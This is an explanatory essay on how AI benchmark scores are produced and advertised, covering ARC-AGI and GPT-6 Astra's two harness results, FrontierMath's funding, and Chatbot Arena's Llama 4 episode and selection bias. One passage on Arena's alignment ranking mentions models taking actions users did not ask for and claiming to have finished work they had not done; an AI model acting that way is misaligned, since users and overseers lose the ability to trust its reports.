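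## ARC-AGI: a test meant to steer research, quoted at a product launch

When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its launch page reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published the same figure that day, along with a lower one, 62.7%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The foundation had built the test to draw researchers to a problem it thought they were neglecting, not to rank products.

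### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objected to judging machines by their skill at particular games. With unlimited training data, a team can bring a system to any level of skill at a game, so the score doesn't show how well the system copes with anything new. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Wang similarly proposed using "intelligence" to mean the rate of improvement.

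The definition takes account of the range of tasks, how far each task differs from what the system already knows (its generalisation difficulty), the knowledge built into the system (its priors) and the system's experience. For a single task, and without the weights in Chollet's full formula, it comes to roughly

efficiency = (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Suppose two programs become equally good at a card game that is equally new to both. Each started with 20 units of built-in knowledge, but one needed 80 units of practice and the other 980. The measure divides by the sum of knowledge and practice, which is 100 for the first program and 1,000 for the second. The first is therefore ten times as intelligent by this measure, although both play equally well.

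Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because Chollet expresses them through the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result, and no general method can find that length. He therefore built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test designed to keep priors and experience small. Its puzzles use small coloured grids and require only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the idea of an object. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

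One puzzle shows pairs of grids with green lines on a black background. In the second grid of each pair, the black areas that the green lines completely enclose have turned yellow. The area inside an outline with a gap stays black. The solver gets a new grid with several green shapes, some closed and some open, and has to colour every cell correctly. Memorising this rule is little help with the next puzzle, which has a different one. But a developer can still generate thousands of similar puzzles and train a system on them. The added experience lowers the system's efficiency under Chollet's formula, but the test score doesn't account for it.

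*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue in which one speaker likes the definition but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence, which in Messick's terms would make it too narrow. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that produces the right grid has learnt the rule well enough to reuse it in closely related tasks. For example, a model that can fill in the enclosed areas should also notice when someone else has filled in the wrong ones.

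### Prizes, open code and limits on computing

ARC Prize started in 2024 as a "crazy $1M experiment" to test whether AGI (artificial general intelligence) needs new ideas (ARC Prize, 2024). The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A prize pays only for results, so entrants bear the cost of failure, whereas DARPA paid research groups in advance and then tested them.

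The contest rules reflect Chollet's objection to skill that comes from large amounts of training data or built-in knowledge. Entries run without internet access, so a team can't send the puzzles to a large commercial model. They also run on limited hardware, and the best entry of 2025 cost $0.20 per task. Winners must publish their code so others can build on it. The grand prize for the puzzle contest required a score of 85%, and nobody won it in the first two years.

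In 2025, ARC Prize paid $25,000 for the highest score and $50,000 for the best paper, which described how very small networks can reason by repeatedly revising an answer. Paying more for an idea than for a winning score suits a funder who wants to know which line of research to follow. In 2026, ARC Prize added prizes in the middle of the contest, the first worth $37,500. ARC Prize (2026) says they are meant to get people to try new ideas and push them further.

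The foundation knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had shifted their priorities to ARC-AGI by the end of 2024, and had heard from several large companies that had started internal projects. The number of papers submitted for prizes rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025 and 708 in 2026. ARC Prize (2025) also claims that the benchmark prompted several open-source methods in which a system refines its answer step by step.

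Most of this evidence comes from the funder, which has an interest in the answer. The number of papers shows that many people took part, but some of them would have done similar work anyway. The best result in the contest rose from 33% to 55.5% in 2024, but scores rose about as much on a separate ranking that allowed large commercial models and a thousand times the computing budget. Small teams could evidently keep up, but it is hard to attribute the progress to the contest's limits when it also happened without them. The prize probably changed what some start-ups and independent researchers did, but its influence on the large developers is harder to establish.

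### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of static puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which the player rotates a container and pours paint until the result matches a target picture.

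The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline. For each level it is

(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

where h is the number of actions in the baseline and a is the number the system took. If the baseline is 12 actions and a model needs 24, it scores 25%. With 36 actions it scores 11%. With 6 it scores 100%, the same as with 12. Later levels count for more, and reasoning between actions is free.

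At the launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In its September analysis of Astra, the foundation instead used the median player among those who finished the level, which is an easier baseline to beat.

A model could therefore score about 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on 62.7% of equally weighted levels and failing the others. The score alone doesn't show what share of the games the model solved. The foundation has found that leading models are closer to the second pattern. Once they understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

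| Date | System | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |
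| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC-AGI-3 | 81.2% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table come from the foundation's own harness. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called Sol's 7.8% both incredibly good and incredibly bad. It was many times higher than any score from the spring, but low for a model that was helping to settle open problems in mathematics.

### The two settings OpenAI changed in July

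OpenAI was also puzzled, and its staff looked at how Sol had played. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the harness. A reasoning model writes private working notes before it acts. The official harness discarded them after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief comments. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

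OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to developers' servers during a test. The semi-private games seem to be harder, since Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the official harness. If the new settings had raised both scores by the same proportion, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games,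 less than Opus 5.

Chollet replied that a harness is off limits if someone made it for the benchmark or put knowledge of the benchmark's format into it. He considered general settings fair if the developer didn't create them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He saw a potential "parity issue" when developers use different settings, but accepted it as long as they report the settings and the cost.

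An experiment with Duke University shows why he drew the line there. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a special harness containing human knowledge about that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. OpenAI's two settings contain no such knowledge and help in any long task.

### 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

By September the foundation had decided to test Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts. Four of these levels show the pattern, with costs rounded to the nearest $100.

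| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model carry forward any visible notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds features the developer designed for managing long conversations. For Astra, these features are the two settings from July, which preserve reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI can read.

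The first harness compares models under identical conditions. ARC Prize treats its results as like for like because a difference between two scores can't come from one developer's better memory software. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness. The second harness measures how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with a score of 99.9%, and its table lists 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote says that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed, and that the changes don't specifically target the benchmark. It doesn't mention that the other two models ran without such settings, and the page leaves out the 62.7%.

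According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own launch coverage. Of the 92.1 percentage points between the two scores, 54.9 come from the new model, which raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 come from the change of harness. The gain within the same harness is still very large, so OpenAI did not need the other comparison to show that Astra was much better.

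The launch page also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who wrote that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels and effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. The 96% comes from the Provider Adapter harness. Efficiency is measured by the number of actions and doesn't account for cost. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the semi-private set. The foundation paid its human participants about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

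TNW writes that OpenAI used the score to declare the era of AGI. The foundation called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and had warned when it launched the third version that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas many tasks outside the laboratory have neither. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that the result was impressive but thought the key unknown was how robustly the model can build a picture of an unfamiliar world. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI's own definition of AGI concerns economically valuable work, so neither score shows whether Astra meets it.

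### What a customer can use the higher figure for

A customer who builds a product on Astra will normally leave the two settings on. The documentation recommends them, they cost nothing extra to enable, and in ARC Prize's tests they made the model better, faster and cheaper. The Standard harness therefore tests the model in a configuration that this customer will never use. TNW notes that any developer can use the same features, so its conclusion that an assembled system scored 99.9% while the product on sale is a model seems wrong for most buyers.

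The higher figure is therefore the better one for a buyer who has already chosen OpenAI and wants to know what Astra can do in such games. A buyer choosing between Astra and a rival needs the rival's score with the rival's own software, which OpenAI's table did not provide for Claude Opus 5. TNW mentions that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level, though a harness made for the games would not meet Chollet's condition.

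The harness also mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. A firm whose software discards the model's earlier reasoning could pay for the most expensive effort level and still get worse results than a firm that spent less.

OpenAI's page discloses that it reports the highest score at any effort level, but this choice made little difference. The six scores in the Provider Adapter harness are all between 96.7% and 99.9%. TNW reports that an earlier draft for journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the score at maximum effort. Reporting the highest score instead of that one added 1.3 points, while the choice of harness added 37.

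### Saturated in one harness but not in the other

ARC-AGI-3 is saturated in the Provider Adapter harness, where it hardly distinguishes between a model that reasons as much as it can and one that doesn't reason at all. In the Standard harness, the same model scores anywhere from 17.5% to 62.7% on the same games. Saturation therefore depends on the harness and the systems being compared as well as the benchmark, so a benchmark that is useless for one comparison can still be informative for another.

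The foundation's next results, announced on 4 December, show the same difference between developers. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its adapter and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. In the Standard harness they scored 70.3% and 49.8%, so the gap grew from 2.5 points to 20.5. Claude Fable 5.2 led in that harness with 81.2%, so a customer who saw only OpenAI's perfect score would not have learnt that a competitor did better under equal conditions. Faisal gives no adapter score for Fable 5.2.

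The older versions leave little room for improvement, whichever harness is used. The five models for which OpenAI gave scores in September got either 97.5% or 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and between 89.2% and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The contest entries then caught up, although they ran offline on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen, competing for the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, won with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed 85%. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the winner's press release, reports that Chen won $442,500 in a contest of 3,543 teams.

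Tufa Labs achieved the best score in the separate contest for ARC-AGI-3, 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. That score is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's in the Standard harness, but the two are not comparable because contestants may design their whole system for these games. The contest's best paper described a way to give a model a complete history of what it has seen and done, which it can search with code. The contest therefore rewarded research on memory, which also accounted for the difference between Astra's two scores.

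With ARC-AGI-2 effectively saturated, the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas. A funder has good reason to move to a new test before every model scores 100%, because a test that several approaches have already passed is little help in deciding which approach to support.

### FrontierMath, which a developer paid for

Astra's launch page also gives a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark made by Epoch AI and funded by a company whose models are tested on it. ARC Prize instead pays people to beat its test.

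In November 2024 Epoch AI presented FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. The best models solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Around that date, Epoch AI disclosed in an updated version of its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, which many of the mathematicians had not known. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, though its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI earlier. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, with only a verbal agreement that it would not train on them.

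There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April, but the model, the computing budget and the set of problems all differed from those of December. Still, because of OpenAI's access, outsiders could no longer tell whether a higher score reflected greater ability. Customers had to trust OpenAI, which was advertising its model with a test it mostly owned.

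Epoch AI therefore began to withhold the solutions to some problems from OpenAI. A model that had learnt the answers should do worse on the withheld part. Tier 4, the hardest set, appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, and Epoch AI kept 20 of them from OpenAI. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of these 20, but only 5 of the 28 the company could access. That is the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. The safeguard doesn't remove every advantage, because a developer that has seen many of the problems knows what kind of mathematics to prepare for.

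Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, presents a corrected set of 43 problems. The set is part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answers in the answer key, like the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, make models look weaker than they are, and a funder could mistake the resulting cap on scores for a limit of the models.

Scores from before and after June 2026 therefore shouldn't be plotted on one curve. But the correction can't explain most of the rise. The best model when Tier 4 launched solved about 5% of the problems, so it failed nearly all of even the sound ones.

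In OpenAI's table, Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 problems, of which Astra solved 40, Fable 5.1 solved 36 and Opus 5 solved 30. Astra's successor can solve at most one more problem, so the tier is no longer useful for measuring progress beyond Astra.

The figure for Fable 5.1 also changed after the launch, falling from 87.8% to 78% and then settling at 83%, according to TNW, which cites Fortune's comparison of archived copies. In a set of 41, those percentages equal 36, 32 and 34 problems, so Astra's lead was 4, 8 or 6 problems depending on when a customer read the page. OpenAI attributed variation of a few points to differences between runs, model versions and harnesses. Anka Reuel, one of the researchers who had interviewed practitioners about benchmarks, and her Stanford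 colleague Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thinks such changes are routine in the last hours before a launch, and proposes that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

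## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: how a public ranking became advertising

Chatbot Arena asks people which of two answers they prefer, whereas SWE-bench and FrontierMath have tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities started it in spring 2023, later renamed it LMArena and now call it Arena. Within two years, developers were quoting its ratings when they launched their models.

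### From votes to ratings

A visitor to the Chatbot Arena website types a question, and two models, labelled "Model A" and "Model B", answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of four options, which are A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site picks the two models and hides their names until after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the visitor. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes by January 2024.

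Ranking the models by their share of wins would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model i a strength β, and the probability that a visitor prefers model i to model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes and converts them to ratings R on a scale like the one for chess players, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

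P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

Suppose model A is rated 1,400 and model B 1,300. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56. A should therefore win 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%, of its battles with B, counting a tie as half a win.

| Lead in rating points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave the predicted win percentages unchanged. A rating of 1,400 therefore doesn't show that a model is good enough for any particular task. An employer or regulator couldn't use it as a fixed pass mark, because the ratings could all stay the same if every model improved equally.

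The formula also predicts results between models that have never been compared directly. If visitors prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by two to one, they should prefer A to C by four to one. This works only if a single number describes each model well enough. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the open model Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 questions from each of several topics, with another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time at programming games in Python and 53% of the time at recommending films. Those win rates correspond to rating leads of nearly 600 points and about 20 points. The single rating averages over whatever visitors happen to ask, so a company whose customers want film recommendations could pay more for a model with a much higher rating and get recommendations that are barely better.

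### What visitors notice and what they miss

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge 160 battles for each of two pairs of models. The students didn't know which model wrote which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the visitors in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. Most of the gap between these rates came from visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

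These mistakes made the better model's lead look smaller than it was. Visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13b in 81% of battles, while the two students preferred it in 87% and 89%. Random mistakes would narrow the gaps between models without changing their order. The danger is that a developer can learn to make wrong or mediocre answers more likeable.

Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers, whose questions might not resemble those in a business or a specialised field. They also noted that the votes measure helpfulness but not safety. The ranking is good evidence of which model hobbyists and researchers enjoy talking to. That helps a company building a general chatbot, but is of little use to a wholesaler who wants a model to copy invoices.

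### Meta's two versions of Maverick

Meta launched Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, releasing two models for anyone to download, Scout and the larger Maverick. Willison's *llama 4* reproduces the launch text, in which Meta claimed a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost for Maverick, with an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is the chess rating system that the Arena used at first.) The score put Maverick in second place.

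The experimental version differed from the one Meta had released. According to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, researchers found in the fine print that Meta had "optimized" the experimental version "for conversationality". The launch text therefore combined the released model's price with the rating of a model that customers couldn't use. The word "experimental" was accurate, but readers had little reason to suspect that the two versions differed so much. When OpenAI later changed two settings for ARC-AGI-3, its customers could at least turn on the same settings.

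The Arena responded within days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. It also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder's *metas llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that these showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

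The Arena then tested the released version. By 11 April, that version ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. In *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*, Wiggers names GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the older models above it. Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental version for conversation.

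Nobody had falsified any votes. Visitors preferred the experimental version, and a company selling a chat service might reasonably have wanted it. But most people who downloaded Maverick wanted to build something with it, and the score of 1417 was for a different model from the one they downloaded.

### Private tests, unequal data and withdrawn models

Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the Arena's own practices favoured a few large companies. They used records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the authors worked for Cohere, a developer whose models are on the Arena. They say they became suspicious when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals.

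The Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names. To identify the developers, Singh and colleagues visited the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025 and asked the models who they were. They attributed 27 private models to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon and none to university laboratories. The comparison between companies is rough, because a model can be wrong about who made it and Meta was preparing a launch during those months. But a developer with 27 private models could see all their ratings and publish only the best.

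Singh and colleagues suspect this had been going on for some time. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI on 20 November and Google again on 21 November. A company can't normally build a new model in a week, so Google had probably been testing several at once.

They also found that the Arena gave some developers far more data than others. A developer that runs its model on its own computers sees every question the Arena sends to the model. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for models from the start-up Reka.

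The data is valuable because questions recur. About 7% of the questions that Cohere received from the Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, varying only the amount of Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge.

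| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies' win rate more than doubled (up 112%), while their general knowledge score fell slightly. So they had become better at answering the kind of question Arena visitors ask, but not at the subjects in the knowledge test.

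The last complaint concerned withdrawn models. The Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. These included 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. The difference is not large, but withdrawals can distort ratings even if they affect both groups equally, because visitors' questions change over time. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025.

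Suppose a model wins 40% of its battles in English and 70% in other languages. If 24% of questions are in other languages, it wins 47% overall and looks slightly below average. If that share later rose to 44%, it would win 53% and look slightly above average. But if the Arena withdrew the model before the rise, its rating would stay at the lower level. Singh and colleagues simulated four models of different strengths and found that withdrawing one halfway through the simulation changed how the others ranked.

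### The Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of these findings. Singh and colleagues had called the private testing an unstated policy. The Arena pointed out that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. Those rules, published by LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, allowed only publicly available models on the ranking. But the Arena also promised to state explicitly in future that every developer may test several variants. So the private testing was public knowledge, but the option to test several variants, which was its most useful part, may not have been.

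The Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying they submit more models because they develop more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Singh and colleagues explain in their paper that Cohere had never tested privately before and submitted its variants to study the system.

The two sides disagree less about data than it seems. The Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its battles, not 8.8%. The paper's low figure (8.9% in a later version) covers only fully open-source models, whose developers publish more than the finished model. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to the Arena's figure. The Arena also said that it shows the best models more often because visitors like them. This is reasonable for a popular website, but it gives the leading companies more data.

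The Arena was right that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, where a model judges the answers, and not by human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results agree closely with the Arena's ranking, but that agreement was among models whose developers had not all trained them this way. The experiment shows that Arena data can help a developer, but not how many rating points the developer would gain.

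Singh and colleagues and the Arena disagreed most about how much a developer gains by choosing among variants. Singh and colleagues had submitted the same small model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052 points, with four other models between them. The Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. The Arena was right, since with errors of that size two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer who can pick the higher of two noisy scores benefits from this noise.

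### Why the best of ten variants looks 15 points too good

Suppose a developer submits ten variants with the same true rating. Each measured rating has an independent error that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The developer publishes only the highest measured rating.

Let F(x) be the probability that a single error is at most x. The largest of ten errors is at most x only if all ten are, and since they are independent, the probability of this is

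P(largest error ≤ x) = F(x)^10

The median of the largest of ten errors is the x for which F(x)^10 = 0.5, where F(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. This gives F(x) = 0.933, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in a normal distribution, or 15 points. The average largest error is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard deviations. The published variant will therefore look about 15 points better than it is, even though no single measurement was biased.

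| Variants tested | Average error of the best one, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

The error grows slowly with the number of variants, so the first few extra variants help a developer most. It shrinks with more votes. If a model faces equally strong opponents whose ratings are known, and nobody votes for a tie, the standard deviation of its rating after n votes is about 347/√n points. That is 10 points after roughly 1,200 votes and 6 after 3,000. With 3,000 votes each, the best of 50 equal variants would be rated about 14 points too high. The Arena estimated 11 points for this case.

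Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains. Their paper gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another, and these can't both describe the same simulation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena's technical comment, objects that the original result depended entirely on how widely the researchers had chosen to spread the scores. That objection is convincing, but it affects only the size of the bias, because Singh and colleagues also prove that the best of several noisy scores is too high on average, whatever the spread.

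Real variants differ in quality, so part of the developer's gain is real. If their true ratings also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best measured score will be about 22 points above the average variant, and half of that gain will be real. If the standard deviation of the true ratings is 30 points, the best score will be about 49 points above average, and only about 5 of those points will come from luck. The Arena argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and under these assumptions it is correct, but "better" here means only that visitors like the model more. Luck alone would have added about 20 points for the best of 27 equal variants, which would hardly explain a fall from 2nd place to 32nd. Tuning the model for conversation explains the fall much better.

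The errors may not be independent either. Variants that the Arena tests in the same weeks may meet the same opponents and unusual visitors. Errors that all ten share raise or lower every score together, so they don't help the developer choose a lucky variant. If half the variance is shared, the 15 points become 11. But a developer who studies the first results before building the next variant can gain more than one who submits ten at once. Some developers choose a variant because it does well on other tests, which reduces the bias on the Arena.

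A model that gains fifteen points would win 52% of battles against a model it used to equal, a difference no customer would notice. But the gain can be enough to move it up several places, and first place is much more useful in advertising than fifth.

### What the new rules fix

Votes from new visitors reduce the bias. If a variant's rating has an error of 15 points after 1,200 votes and the variant then receives 2,000 unbiased votes, about 6 points of error remain in the combined rating. If the Arena counts only the new votes, no bias remains on average. The Arena therefore announced in its reply that when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. But developers advertise on launch day, before most of those votes arrive.

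The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, go further. If a developer tested a model anonymously, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the model has enough votes after its release. Under the version updated on 30 April 2026, a developer that wants to publish an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, or the model isn't public within two weeks, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it has retested it.

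These rules would have caught the Maverick substitution, but they deal less well with selective reporting. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish the score of every private variant and allow perhaps three at a time. The Arena still allows several and shares their scores only with the developer. It argues that companies test many variations privately anyway, and that the Arena lets the public take part. That is a good reason to allow the tests, since a developer has to choose a version somehow, but it doesn't justify hiding the number of variants, which readers need to judge a launch-day score.

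### From university project to paid evaluator

The Arena first ran on grants and donations, including some from Google's Kaggle and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In April 2025, the month of the Llama 4 episode, it became a company called Arena Intelligence Inc. (Yeniçağ, *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor*). It has since raised $450 million.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
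|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | – |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million (December 2025) |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | $100 million (June 2026) |

PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025) cites unnamed sources for the first valuation. UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation* gives the October figures.

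The revenue comes from selling developers and other firms detailed analyses of how models perform, based on visitors' feedback, a service the company launched in September 2025. When it announced its January funding, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that annualised revenue from paid evaluations had reached $100 million by June.

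The Arena earns money from companies whose products it ranks, much as credit rating agencies do. There is no public evidence that paying has improved anyone's rank, and blind voting makes crude favouritism difficult. But the Arena still decides which models appear, how often they appear, when to retire them and which votes to discard. A customer could also climb the ranking without favouritism by buying a detailed account of what visitors like and training its next model to suit them.

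In its October announcement, the company argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use, according to IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*. It has added a ranking for alignment, which here means how well a model keeps to what its user wants. The ranking covers actions that users didn't ask for, false attributions, and claims to have finished work that the model hasn't done. OpenAI's models did well in the preliminary results, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. The ranking partly provides the safety measure that the Arena lacked in 2024. It also makes the company's independence more important, because users can tell which answer is more pleasant but may not notice that a model has lied about its work.

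### Whether a high rank brings in money

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were now using Arena scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment, but he gave no data. Many in the industry seem to believe the claim, and it would explain why Meta put a rating in its launch text. No study published in 2026 or earlier seems to measure how a model's Arena rank affects its sales or its developer's funding.

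The Arena's growth shows that developers will pay for evaluations and that investors expect them to pay more, but it doesn't show that the ranking influences customers. Developers may be paying for help with improving their models, which would be worth the money even if no customer looked at the ranking. The survey of chief information officers that Ganhotra cites doesn't show how often a score changed which model they chose.

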